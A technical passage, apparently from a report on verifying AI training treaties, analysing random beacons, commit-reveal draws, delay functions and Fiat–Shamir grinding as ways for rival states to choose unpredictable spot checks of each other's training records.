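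A software flaw can also defeat the threshold. From June 2024 to February 2025, a flaw in drand would have let one rogue member issue commands on behalf of the others. According to McClurg's *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (2025), that member could have run a series of resharings, removed the other nodes and recovered the private key. A member of the League found the flaw, and Randamu, the company that maintains the software, released a fix the next day. McClurg says an attack would have been obvious to many people and none took place on any major drand network. At the time, the project had no money for a bug bounty. In 2026, Filecoin, a data storage network that depends on drand, granted $120,000 to operate and maintain drand.

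Auditors can already build on quicknet. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses it to choose which items from a private dataset the owner must reveal. The protocol assumes that fewer than the threshold number of nodes collude.

A state would have to decide whether it believed that about its rival. It would need to know who runs each node, where the servers are, and which governments could compel the operators to hand over their shares, because a large membership offers little protection if most members answer to the same government. It would also want to inspect the software, since a flaw in it could affect every node at once.

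Two rival states could set up their own network with the same software. Suppose each state ran three nodes, five other countries ran one each, and the threshold was six. Either state would need help from three of the five outside nodes to predict the numbers, which would take six nodes working together, or to halt the network, which would take six of the 11 nodes dropping out. Neither state would have to trust the other, but both would have to agree on which five countries were independent.

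### Quantum beacons and certified randomness

Quantum physics can be used to show that a number did not exist before the draw. According to ICFO's *NIST and Partners Use Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory* (2025), NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder built the first generator that uses entangled particles to produce verifiable random numbers. They publish the numbers for free through the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy).

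The method relies on a Bell test, which resembles a game for two separated devices. One receives a random bit x and answers with a bit a. The other receives y and answers with b. They win if

a ⊕ b = x · y

The two devices must answer before a signal could travel between them, so neither answer can depend on the other device's input. Devices with prepared answers can win for at most three of the four possible pairs of inputs, for example by always answering 0. Devices that measure entangled particles can win about 85 percent of the time. A win rate reliably above 75 percent therefore shows that the answers were not all fixed in advance, even if the experimenters do not trust the maker of the devices. *Serving Verifiable, Device-Independent Randomness to the Public* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2023) bases the guarantee on the impossibility of sending signals faster than light.

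The answers contain some randomness but are not evenly distributed, so a further calculation has to turn them into uniform bits. *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage* warns that someone could tamper with this step. CURBy records the step in several hash chains that refer to each other, so outsiders can trace the process.

For rival states, the main weakness is that the published data do not prove the experiment took place. An ordinary computer given both x and y can win every round, so a laboratory could invent convincing results. NIST therefore describes Bell tests as assurance for the people running the experiment. A rival state would want its own scientists in the laboratory, controlling at least one of the devices or its inputs.

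In its first 40 days, CURBy completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, with one attempt about every eight minutes on average. That is frequent enough for a training spot check, but the agreement would need a rule for failed attempts. If the rule were to use the next successful attempt, a beacon operator who disliked a result could report a failure and get another draw.

China has a similar beacon, a public service that draws on a device-independent quantum generator, meaning one that does not rely on trust in the devices. A team led by the University of Science and Technology of China published its work on the service in November 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, to which the university belongs, says the service uses post-quantum cryptography to prove its identity. The United States would object to relying on this beacon alone for the same reason that China would object to relying on the NIST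 beacon alone.

A quantum computer can provide evidence of fresh randomness to a customer who has no access to the machine. Yeoh and colleagues build on a method in which the customer sends the provider random quantum circuits, which are short programs for a quantum computer. The provider runs them and returns the results within a time limit. For each result z, the customer uses an ordinary computer to calculate p(z), the probability that an ideal quantum computer would produce it. With n qubits, there are N = 2ⁿ possible results, and the score is

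N × (average of p(z)) − 1

Random guesses score about 0, and an ideal quantum computer scores about 1, because it produces likely results more often than unlikely ones. A high enough score implies that the results contain fresh randomness, provided no ordinary computer can imitate them within the time limit. Checking takes a lot of computation, because the customer has to do the slow simulation afterwards to calculate the score. The circuits therefore have to be large enough that the provider can't fake the results in time, but small enough that the results can still be checked.

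In the original method, an outsider cannot verify that the customer chose the circuits honestly or that the provider answered on time. Verifiable Random Sampling, the 2026 protocol of Yeoh and colleagues, uses a blockchain to make both verifiable. The protocol then combines the results with another random number that stays secret until the provider has posted the results, so a provider that runs the circuits several times cannot know which set of results would lead to a favorable final number.

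If there is nobody to keep that second number secret, the protocol can take it from the hash of the block that contains the results, though the block's producer might then influence the outcome. Yeoh and colleagues say that existing quantum computers can run the protocol and that, unlike a conventional beacon, it shows a value is fresh even if the provider is dishonest. Instead of trusting the provider's word, a rival state would have to believe that the provider had no secret computer or algorithm fast enough to fake the results, and that nobody controlled the blockchain.

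Merkulov and Arnon replace the time-limited simulation with cryptography that quantum computers are assumed unable to break. In two of their three versions, checking takes an impractical amount of computation. The third gives the verifier a secret shortcut, called a trapdoor, that makes checking efficient.

### Combining an American and a Chinese beacon

Two states could combine their national beacons so that neither has to trust the other's. The NIST format includes advance commitments for this purpose. If the prover's deadline is 11:55, for example, each beacon publishes the hash of its next local value at 12:00 and the value at 12:01. Anyone can check the values against the hashes and combine them into a seed. Neither operator can adjust its value after seeing the other's, so one honest beacon is enough to make the result random.

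The seed has to use the local values because the hashes commit to them, whereas an operator could still alter its main output after 12:00. Users also need to save both hashes before either value appears, or an operator might later claim to have committed to something else. The two services would have to keep the same schedule, and if the Chinese beacon does not publish advance commitments, its operators would have to add them.

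If the United States were checking a Chinese developer, the Chinese government would know its own beacon's value early but could not work out the seed from it. The United States could not choose which segments to see because it would not know the Chinese value when it committed to its own. Other governments would need to believe that at least one of the two beacons was honest, and a third beacon could reassure them. Kelsey and colleagues mention projects in Chile and Brazil that planned to use the NIST format.

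One beacon's operator could still withhold its value after seeing the other's. The shared format would show that a value was missing, but the states would need to agree beforehand on what to do in that case.

### Post-quantum security

A large quantum computer could break the BLS signatures that drand uses. *RANDAO Breaks at L*, a 2026 post about the Ethereum blockchain, explains that such a machine could calculate BLS private keys from public keys. An attacker who did this to quicknet's public key could predict every future number without help from any member, but could not change the numbers. Past spot checks would remain sound, provided nobody had the private key when the prover committed.

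All drand networks depend on curves that allow pairings, as drand's *Verifying the `quicknet` beacons on Ethereum* explains. Quicknet uses BLS12-381, while a newer network, evmnet, uses an older curve, BN254, to work with more blockchains. The independent software project future-drand estimates that breaking evmnet with ordinary computers would take about 2⁸⁰ operations, compared with more than 2¹²⁰ for quicknet, so quicknet is the safer choice for an audit.

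The League has not published a date for a replacement. In *Future of drand*, updated in August 2026, Cloudflare says only that it "would like to investigate" post-quantum methods. According to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* (2026), group signatures are often the hardest part of a distributed system to replace. BLS can combine any number of signatures into a single signature of 48 to 192 bytes, but no post-quantum method keeps the combined signature at a constant size. A direct replacement for drand would also have to allow only one valid signature per round. Otherwise, the members who assembled the signature could choose among several random numbers.

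Members can instead contribute new random numbers for each draw. *Post-Quantum Secure Decentralized Random Number Generation Protocol with Two Rounds of Communication* (2025) describes a way to do this using lattice-based cryptography, which quantum computers are not known to break. The members need a common string of data from a trusted third party. They can reuse it for many draws, but rival states would first have to agree on who creates it.

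The NIST beacon is less exposed to quantum attacks because its random numbers come from physical generators. Its format supports RSA signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge. A forger could publish false pulses but could not use the signing key to predict the generators' output. If two national beacons combine their values, the advance commitments depend only on a hash function, which quantum computers weaken far less than they weaken RSA or BLS. The two states could therefore switch to post-quantum signatures without changing how they draw the seed.

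## Joint draws between rival states, and the advantage of revealing last

In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin over the telephone. In a simple version of the method, Alice writes down "heads" or "tails" followed by a long random string, and reads Bob a hash of what she wrote. Bob calls the toss. Alice then reads out what she wrote, and Bob checks it against the hash. He wins if his call matches her answer. Alice can't change her answer after hearing the call, and the random string stops Bob working it out from the hash.

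Two states can draw a seed together by exchanging hashes of their random numbers, then revealing the numbers and adding them. This is called a commit-reveal draw, and any number of parties can take part.

The weak point is the last step, because Alice knows the result as soon as Bob calls and can hang up if she has lost. In a draw between states, whichever state reveals second can likewise work out the seed before revealing its own number, and then withhold that number. Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta (2023), in *Poster*, call this a last-revealer attack.

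### What a refusal is worth

Suppose the agreement requires one new draw whenever a number is missing. The prover waits for the verifier's number, computes the seed and looks at the list. If the list misses all 100 false segments in the standing example, the prover reveals its number. Otherwise it claims a technical fault and gets a second list. With 300 checks, this raises its chance of escaping detection from 4.7 to about 9 percent. Using the verifier's number alone as the seed would not help, because the prover would still have two lists to choose from.

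The advantage grows quickly when the prover controls several contributions, for example through allied governments. Its allies can wait until everyone else has revealed. If the draw leaves out missing numbers, each combination of revealed and withheld numbers gives a different seed, so five contributions let the prover choose among 2⁵ = 32 lists. The chance that at least one list misses every false segment is about 78 percent.

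| Numbers the prover can withhold | Lists to choose from | Escape, 300 checks | Escape, 450 checks | Escape, 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 2 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 4 | 17% | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 32 | 78% | 27% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2.5% |

Against 32 lists, bringing the escape probability back to 5 percent takes about 620 checks. But the verifier may be the one that refuses. If it wants the last segment, which contains the finished model, one refusal raises its chance of getting that segment from 3 to 5.9 percent. A longer list also raises that chance.

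With two parties, a simple precaution is to have the prover reveal first. The prover must then decide whether to reveal before it knows the seed, and only the verifier can refuse after learning it. This does not work if one draw selects segments from both states' training runs, because each state is then a prover. They would need two draws, one for each state's runs, in which the state being checked reveals first.

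### Cleve's limit

A longer exchange of messages can reduce the last revealer's advantage but can't remove it. Cleve (1986) proved this in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* for any two-party coin toss in which the honest side must still produce a result if the other side stops.

The proof is based on each side's fallback bit, which is the result that side would use if the other went silent at that point in the exchange. The two fallback bits are independent before the first message and agree after the last, so the agreement must develop at some step in between. A cheater can exploit that step by looking at its own fallback bit, then either stopping at once or sending one more message first, depending on which result it wants.

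Cleve lists 4r + 1 such cheaters for an exchange of r rounds and shows that at least one of them does well. If honest parties always agree on the result, that cheater can move the chance of heads away from one half by at least

1/(8r + 2)

This bias is 10 percentage points for one round and about 0.12 points for 100 rounds. The cheater needs hardly more computing power than an honest party, so stronger cryptography does not help. The problem also arises in larger groups when at least half the members cheat together, but a group with an honest majority can toss a fair coin.

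For more than 20 years, the best known method was to toss many coins and take the majority. One refusal then seldom changes the outcome, but the remaining bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds. In 2009, *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, presented a method that reduces the bias to 1/(4r − c), where c is a constant. This is within about a factor of two of Cleve's limit.

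Their protocol hides when the result appears. A preliminary joint computation picks a secret round. In each earlier round, each side receives a fresh random bit unrelated to the other side's. From the secret round on, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one side stops, the other uses the last bit it received. A cheater gains nothing by stopping before the secret round, when the bits are still unrelated, or after it, when the other side already has the result. It would have to stop in exactly the secret round, without knowing which one that is.

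A general version of the protocol can produce a whole seed and limits bias to about 1/(2r) over r rounds. With 100 rounds, a prover could add roughly half a percentage point to its escape probability, compared with about 4.5 points in the simple draw. Haitner and Tsfadia (2017) came close to Cleve's limit for three parties in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol*.

### Treating a refusal as a violation

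Cleve's limit applies only if the honest side has to produce a result after the other stops. In Blum's protocol, it can instead declare the other side a cheater and end the protocol, which Moran and colleagues accept is enough for some purposes. It might be enough between states, because everyone can see that a number is missing and an agreement can count a missing number as a failed check. The prover would then gain nothing by withholding its number, since it would only want to do so when the resulting list was going to expose it.

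A state can stage an outage, just as it can to excuse a late commitment. The other side may also be at fault, since a verifier that wanted to accuse its rival could jam the connection just before the deadline. Because an adversary may control the communication channel, Moran and colleagues require a result even when one party goes silent.

Governments would probably insist on some exception for real faults. How much an excuse helps a cheating prover then depends on whether the missed draw is replaced. Suppose the other side accepts a prover's excuse half the time. If an accepted excuse leads to one new draw, the escape probability in the standing example rises from 4.7 to 6.9 percent. If it cancels the check, the probability rises to 52 percent. An agreement can therefore allow exceptions for outages as long as the missed draw is always replaced.

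### The record of Ethereum's RANDAO

The Ethereum blockchain has run a public draw with this weakness for years. Its participants, called validators, deposit currency as a stake. Every 12 seconds, one validator may add a block of transactions and earn a reward. A random number called RANDAO determines which one, and validators with a larger stake get more turns.

Each block changes the RANDAO value. The validator proposing the block signs the number of the current epoch, a period of 32 blocks, and combines a hash of the signature with the running value by XOR. A validator has only one valid signature for each epoch, so it can withhold its contribution but can't alter it. The value at the end of the epoch determines which validators propose blocks in a later epoch. Someone who controls the last k turns to propose in an epoch can therefore choose among 2ᵏ outcomes, but loses the reward for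 every block withheld.

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the best possible strategy for withholding blocks. *Forking the RANDAO*, by Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, adds a second method, in which an attacker can remove an honest validator's contribution from the draw by building a private branch of the chain that skips the validator's block and then getting the network to adopt that branch.

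| Attacker's share of the stake | Share of blocks by withholding | Share of blocks with both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

These gains are modest, and nobody seems to have taken them. Alpturer and Weinberg found no unusual number of missing blocks at the ends of epochs. Nagy and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of manipulation in two years of data up to October 2024. The largest staking group, Lido, published all its final blocks on 12,883 occasions when withholding some would have earned it more turns.

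Two states running a joint draw could not assume that manipulation would gain so little or that the other side would show such restraint. An attacker with 20 percent of Ethereum's stake controls the last five turns in only one epoch out of 3,125, whereas a state in a joint draw takes part every time. Manipulation also wins a validator only a few extra blocks, while a single favorable list of checks can hide a treaty violation.

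Later work on Ethereum confirms that the gain from manipulation depends on the prize. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, studied rewards that vary with the pattern of blocks. An attacker with 30 percent of the stake increases its income by about 5 percent when rewards are equal, and by more than 10 percent when five blocks in a row bring a large bonus. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, warn that staking groups might collude temporarily to capture a single lucrative turn. This is closer to the position of a state that has one bad training run to hide.

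Alpturer and colleagues also tested a penalty for missing blocks that is highest at the end of the epoch and rises when several are missing together. The penalty for missing the last block is eight times that for missing the eighth-to-last. For attackers with 5 to 10 percent of the stake, a large enough penalty made manipulation unprofitable, while an isolated block missed by accident earlier in the epoch drew little or no penalty. An agreement between states could similarly punish a state more for refusing to reveal its number after the others are out than for failing to commit in the first place.

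Someone would still have to decide which failures were accidents. Nagy and colleagues doubt that Ethereum's users could agree to punish manipulators, and two rival governments might not agree either. Allowing each state a fixed number of failures would avoid disputes over individual cases. According to Alpturer and colleagues, people who run a validator on their own miss about 1 to 2 percent of their turns by accident. If an honest state failed to reveal 2 percent of the time, and two failures were allowed in every 20 draws, it would exceed the limit and be wrongly accused in about 0.7 percent of 20-draw periods.

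That allowance would quickly expose a prover that falsified 100 segments in every run, because the prover would have to refuse about 19 lists out of 20. But a prover that cheated in only one run could save both failures for that run and see up to three lists, which would raise its chance of escaping to 13 percent.

### Drawing lots for the last place

*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) still lets parties refuse to reveal, but makes it harder for a party to arrange to reveal last. Each party hashes its secret number, hashes the result again and publishes this second hash. In the first round of reveals, each party publishes its first hash. These first hashes determine a random order for the second round, in which the parties reveal their secret numbers. The final result is a hash of all the numbers.

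Suppose a prover controls five of ten contributions and the draw leaves out any that are missing. In an ordinary commit-reveal draw, the prover can hold back all five until the end, which gives it the 78 percent escape probability calculated above. If the contributions are revealed in a random order, the prover's five come last in only one of 252 draws on average, and its escape probability averages about 11 percent. Random ordering helps less with two states, because the prover still reveals last half the time. Its escape probability then averages 6.9 percent, compared with 4.7 percent if the rules always make it reveal first.

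The first round also has a last revealer, which can see the order before it publishes its hash and can refuse to publish if it dislikes its place. Lee and Gee require a deposit from every participant to discourage this. They leave formal security proofs to future work.

### Delay functions

Another approach is to delay the result until it is too late to influence anyone's decision. A verifiable delay function (VDF) is a calculation that takes a set time, even when spread over many machines, but its result is quick to check. If the seed is the output of an hour-long calculation on the combined numbers, a party that has five minutes to contribute can't find out in time whether the seed would suit it.

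The usual calculation is repeated squaring. Take a starting number x and a large number M that is the product of two secret primes. Square x, keep the remainder after division by M, square that, and continue for n steps. The result is

y = x^(2ⁿ) mod M

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra machines don't speed up the calculation. With x = 2 and modulus M = 77, the first four squarings give 4, 16, 25 and 9, and the next four repeat those values.

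Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat whenever the exponent grows by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the exponent 2⁸ = 256 can be replaced by 16, its remainder after division by 60. Four squarings then give the same result as eight. With realistic numbers, the shortcut cuts the computation from hours to a fraction of a second, so the method requires that nobody know the factors of M.

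To convince others without making them repeat the calculation, whoever performs it adds a short proof. Mondal and colleagues describe two kinds. In the one invented by Benjamin Wesolowski, a hash of x and y determines a prime number ℓ. Let q be the whole-number part of 2ⁿ/ℓ and r the remainder. The proof is π = x^q mod M, and anyone can check that

π^ℓ · x^r mod M = y

In the small example, suppose ℓ is 5. Since 256 = 5 × 51 + 1, the proof is 2⁵¹ mod 77 = 57. The checker computes 57⁵ × 2 mod 77, which gives 9, as it should. Checking takes about the same work however long the original calculation took. In the other kind of proof, by Krzysztof Pietrzak, the checker keeps halving the calculation until only one squaring is left to verify.

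### Unicorn, Bicorn and faster hardware

Unicorn, an early protocol of this type by Arjen Lenstra and Wesolowski, does not use commitments. Everyone openly posts a number within a fixed period, and a delay function turns the combined numbers into the result. Refusing to post achieves nothing, because nobody knows the result when they have to decide.

This depends on the delay being long enough for the fastest machine anyone owns. Suppose the prover's records are final at 12:00 and both states must post their numbers by 12:05. The designers believe the delay function takes 60 minutes on the best hardware, but the prover's secret machines are ten times faster and finish in six. If the verifier posts at 12:00, the prover's first result arrives at 12:06, a minute too late. In general, with a contribution period w and a machine s times faster than assumed, the delay D must satisfy

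D > s × w

The 60-minute delay is therefore safe with a five-minute period until someone has hardware 12 times faster than assumed. With a ten-minute period, hardware six times faster would be enough to defeat it. A prover with hardware that fast could wait for the verifier's number, test 100 numbers of its own on 100 machines, and post the best one. It would escape 99 percent of the time. If both states had first committed to their numbers, the prover could only choose between revealing its number and refusing, and it would escape 9 percent of the time. A round of commitments takes little effort and gives protection in case the delay turns out to be too short.

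Faster machines also give their owner the result early. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) puts the head start at D(1 − 1/s), which is 54 minutes in this example. That would be disastrous for a lottery, but it matters little for a spot check as long as the prover had to commit to its records before anyone posted a number.

Unicorn's other drawback is that someone must run the long calculation for every draw. Bicorn, a later family of protocols, avoids this when everyone cooperates. Each party commits to its number in a form that a long calculation can open. If all parties reveal their numbers, the result is available immediately. If one refuses, the others run the calculation to recover its number, so the refusal doesn't change the result.

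Mondal and colleagues point out that a party that holds back its number while the others reveal theirs can still compute the result at once, whereas the others have to wait for the delay. A prover that did this would learn the list early, as it would with fast hardware, but could no longer rewrite its records. The commitment period has to be short here too, because a party with a fast machine could otherwise open the other side's number before committing to its own.

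### Attacks on delay functions, and their cost

Anyone who knows the prime factors of M can bypass the repeated squaring altogether. A large quantum computer could find them, and whoever created M could have kept them. Rival states would have to create M together in a way that hides the primes from both. Ethereum's developers faced a similar problem when they planned a delay function for its random numbers. CoinDesk reported that researchers at ZenGo had found a vulnerability in Diogenes, a protocol meant to support that plan, and that its developer, Ligero, was redrafting it.

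Some beacons give each participant a secret shortcut, so that a round's leader can produce the result quickly, while the others can still compute it slowly. Raikwar and Gligoroski describe an attack on one such beacon, RandRunner. A powerful attacker that becomes leader withholds its result and knocks the next leaders offline. While the others compute slowly, the attacker works ahead and learns future results before anyone else.

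Shang and Chen ask whether an attack would pay. In their model, an attacker rents machines that are s times faster than everyone else's at a cost of c dollars a second, and wins a prize worth V dollars if it learns the result first. It pays cD/s to run the calculation, so the attack is unprofitable only if

D ≥ sV/c

If machines that run three times faster cost 5 cents a second, the delay must be ten minutes for a prize of $10 and 100 minutes for a prize of $100. In an example based on Ethereum, where the machines are cheaper, the delay would have to be about three days for a typical prize of $50 and 629 days for a prize of $10,000. Shang and Chen conclude that many proposed delays of a few seconds are too short.

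The formula is of little use for a draw between states. At the first set of prices, a secret worth $1 million to a government would require a delay of almost two years, and the computing bill would hardly deter a government anyway. The model also treats early knowledge as worth the full prize, which isn't true once the prover's records are final. Two states would do better to rely on the speed limit D > s × w, with a generous allowance for secret hardware. Shang and Chen cite benchmarks in which specialized hardware is two to ten times faster than a basic implementation.

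Nagy and colleagues think a well-chosen delay function would cure RANDAO's bias, even if most participants are dishonest, but say it is difficult to introduce and makes heavy demands on hardware. Ethereum has to produce a value every few minutes, whereas states that check a training run once a day or once a month could easily wait an hour for the seed, which would allow a much larger margin.

### Recovering a withheld number

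Other contributors can recover a missing number without a long calculation if its owner has already sent them encrypted shares of it. Each party splits its number into these shares, much as drand's members do when they create their signing key, and sends one to every other party along with its commitment. If a party later refuses to reveal its number, the others can rebuild it once they have a threshold number of shares. Raikwar and Gligoroski describe several protocols that work this way, including SCRAPE and HydRand. These protocols let anyone check that the encrypted shares are valid before the draw continues.

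The threshold has to be high enough that dishonest parties can't rebuild everyone's numbers early, and low enough that honest parties can rebuild a missing number without them. With n parties, of which d are dishonest, the threshold t must satisfy

d < t ≤ n − d

This is possible only if fewer than half the parties are dishonest, and Cleve's limit applies once half or more are. No threshold works with two parties, because if one share is enough to recover a number, each state can read the other's immediately, and if two are needed, neither can recover anything without the other's help.

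The two states would therefore need other countries to take part. Suppose each state has one seat, five other countries have one each, and it takes four seats to reconstruct the seed. A prover with two allies among the five could neither learn the seed early nor block it by withholding shares. An outage in the prover's capital would no longer matter, because the other governments would already hold their shares. With a third ally, the prover could reconstruct every number before the draw.

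## Deriving the challenge from the commitment itself

A joint draw needs other parties to respond at the right moment. The prover can avoid this by computing the challenge alone, from a hash of its own commitment. This is the Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986 to build digital signatures. It suits any exchange in which the verifier contributes only random numbers. Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that the prover replaces each of those numbers with a hash of everything the verifier would have seen up to that point.

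For a training record, the method has four steps:

1. The prover finishes the run and computes the Merkle root R.
2. It computes the seed as H(R).
3. A public rule turns the seed into a list of 300 segments.
4. The prover hands over R, the listed segments and their Merkle paths.

The verifier recomputes H(R), derives the same list, checks the paths and re-runs the segments. The prover can't simply replace a false segment on the list with a properly trained one, because that would change the root and produce a different list.

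### What a treaty would gain

Two governments that had cut off contact could still use this method, with a third country carrying the files. Nobody can delay the draw or refuse to reveal a number, and there is no beacon operator to trust. The verifier can't influence which segments are chosen, because it has no input into the draw. A government that joins the treaty ten years later can recompute the list from the root, although it would still need access to the segments to re-run them.

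The security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a fresh random number for each new input and the same number whenever that input is repeated. Nobody can predict an output without querying the oracle, so a prover can only try records one at a time and can't work back from a convenient list of checks to a record that produces it. A real hash function is a short public program, and Arnon and Yogev note that most systems built on the method assume that their hash function is as safe as the oracle.

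Even a perfect random oracle doesn't limit how many inputs a prover can try. This hardly matters in the cryptographic proofs that normally use this method, because a false statement would pass only a tiny fraction of the possible challenges. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes such proofs for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It shows that trying Q inputs reduces security by at most Q/2^κ, where κ is the length of the hash in bits. With a 256-bit hash and 2⁶⁰ tries, the bound is 1 in 2¹⁹⁶. Repeated tries matter much more in a spot check of 300 segments from the standing example, where about one list in 21 misses every false segment.

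### Grinding without retraining

The prover can get a new list without retraining by adding a space to a code comment or changing the time in a log entry, then recomputing the hashes between that file and the root. A run of 10,000 segments has a tree of 14 layers, so each try takes only a few dozen hashes. This is true even for large files, because SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so the prover can put the changeable bytes last and reuse the work on everything before them.

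In the standing example, the prover needs about 21 tries on average to get past 300 checks, which takes a laptop well under a second. The prover then publishes only the version that worked. Anyone can confirm that the list follows from the root, but nobody can see the discarded versions. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes, in a discussion of checks on language models' outputs, that the method makes a challenge reproducible but "does not make a worker-chosen transcript unpredictable to that worker".

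Strict rules on file formats would not prevent this. Even if an agreement banned comments and spare fields, the prover could still vary the invented contents of its false segments, and nobody re-runs those segments if the search succeeds.

### How many more segments to check

A prover that makes T tries escapes with a probability of at most Tε. Suppose the verifier wants to hold this to 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, against a prover that can make 2⁶⁰ tries. Then

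ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰

In the standing example, this takes 4,975 checks instead of 300, which is just under half the run. (The approximation (1 − F/N)^k would give about 6,900, but it is accurate only when k is small relative to N.) It is reasonable to allow for 2⁶⁰ tries by a state, since Bitcoin's miners compute that many hashes in about a thousandth of a second. Against 2⁸⁰ tries, the verifier would need to check about 5,620 segments.

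The larger sample also protects only against falsification on the assumed scale. The table gives the average number of tries a prover needs to find a list that misses all its false segments.

| Segments checked, out of 10,000 | Tries needed with 100 false segments | Tries needed with 10 false segments |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 450 | 102 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 5.6 billion | 9.3 |
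| 4,975 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 980 |

If the prover couldn't influence which segments were checked, re-running half of them would catch at least one of ten false segments 99.9 percent of the time. But a prover that can grind, by changing its commitment until the resulting list omits all ten, would pass the same check in about a thousand tries.

### Choosing among training seeds

Choi and colleagues apply a related idea to the training itself. Their training seed includes a 32-bit number that the prover picks, so the prover can choose among 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of starting weights and data order. The prover cannot use this choice to influence which segments the verifier re-runs, as long as the verifier's list comes from a separate source.

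The choice helps only with properties that the prover can test without training. For example, the prover could look for a data order that puts certain items in the last of the run's 18 segments. A given item lands there about one time in 18, so trying 4.3 billion seeds is enough to place seven chosen items (18⁷ is 612 million) but probably not eight. The prover could also choose the signs of about 32 of the model's 124 million starting weights, because each additional sign doubles the search. 32 signs are far too few to start the model near a target set of weights. The prover could not train on every seed and compare the results, because that would take 136 years even at one second per run.

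The prover can get around the 32-bit limit, because adding a space to one document or listing the files in a different order before hashing them also produces a new seed. But the gain grows very slowly. With 2⁸⁰ tries, the prover could place about 19 items instead of seven. The argument again assumes the hash function is a random oracle. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no real hash function is one, and leave finding a more suitable tool to future work.

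*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) deals with a similar problem in ZkAudit, a protocol for auditing secret models. The trainer commits to its dataset and publishes zero-knowledge proofs covering every step of training, so nobody has to re-run a sample. The protocol still needs random numbers to set the data order, because a malicious trainer could otherwise choose an order that gives the model hidden behavior on particular inputs.

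In the main version of ZkAudit, the order of the training data is set by random bits from a public, timestamped source. The trainer first posts its commitments to the individual data items, sorted by value so that it can't choose their sequence. An appendix replaces the public source with the Merkle root of the committed data, which the trainer hashes repeatedly if it needs more bits. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say this relies on a random-oracle assumption only slightly stronger than what the main version needs, though they accept that real hash functions don't satisfy it.

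The substitution also lets the trainer grind, which a random oracle would not prevent. Changing a data item slightly gives the trainer a new root and a new order, so it can train on many orders in secret and produce proofs only for the run it prefers. In tests on an image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Training is far quicker, so extra trial runs would add little to the total time. The data order would then no longer be random, even though every proved step would still be genuine.

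### Whether the last to post can gain

When several parties commit, a hash of all their commitments can serve as the seed. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider this for a network of independent computers that run a language model together. Some of the computers act as verifiers, which recompute the model's hidden states (the numbers that pass between its layers) and each post a Merkle root of their results. A draw then selects entries for the verifiers to open, which exposes verifiers that skipped the work.

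The paper gives two different rules for this draw. In the security analysis, the seed is a public hash of all the roots:

R = H(r₁ ‖ r₂ ‖ … ‖ rₙ)

A verifier that posts its root last can predict the sample, although Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can do so when committing because the protocol computes the seed only after every root is in. The verifier can privately compute the seed hash that each candidate root would produce, then post a root that gives it a favorable sample. If a tenth of its entries are wrong, the draw opens 50 and the check tolerates no wrong entries, each candidate root has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, chance of passing. The verifier could therefore expect to find a passing root in about 200 tries.

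The protocol description instead uses a verifiable random function (VRF), which works like a hash with a secret key. Only the key holder can compute the output, but the holder also publishes a proof that lets anyone check it. A coordinator called the Scheduler holds the secret key and registers the matching public key in advance. Once the roots are submitted, the Scheduler applies the function to them to get the seed. Each set of roots has only one valid output, so the Scheduler can't choose a different seed.

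Under this second rule, a verifier gains nothing by posting last, because it can't compute the seed for the roots it is considering. A dishonest Scheduler could test roots for an accomplice, and the published proof would still be valid. In tests by Wang and colleagues, collusion succeeded 6.4 times as often without the VRF.

Two states could adapt this rule. The verifier would register a public key before the run, then apply its VRF to the prover's root. The prover couldn't grind without the verifier's secret key, and the verifier couldn't steer the list because it wouldn't control the root. Outsiders could check the result. But the verifier would have to be available to answer, and it could refuse to publish a list it disliked. If the prover stole the secret key, it could grind undetected until the verifier replaced it.

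### Inputs left out of the hash

Grinding is possible even when designers apply the Fiat–Shamir method correctly. If they leave something out of the hash, the prover can compute the challenge first and choose the missing item afterward, so it needs only one try. For example, if the seed is a hash of the data and settings but not of the checkpoints, the prover knows which segments will be checked before it has fixed any checkpoint, and it can falsify the other 9,700.

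*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, 2026) describes a flaw in proof-checking software for Linea, a network that processes Ethereum transactions. Auditors examined the software in September 2023, before its release. It computed its final challenge without including two of the prover's messages, so a dishonest prover could have chosen those messages to fit the challenge, and the software would have accepted a false statement every time. The maintainers of the underlying code library confirmed the flaw and issued a critical advisory in October 2023. They fixed it by computing the challenge only after all the prover's messages were in the hash. Ciobotaru and colleagues say such omissions often come from attempts to make software faster.

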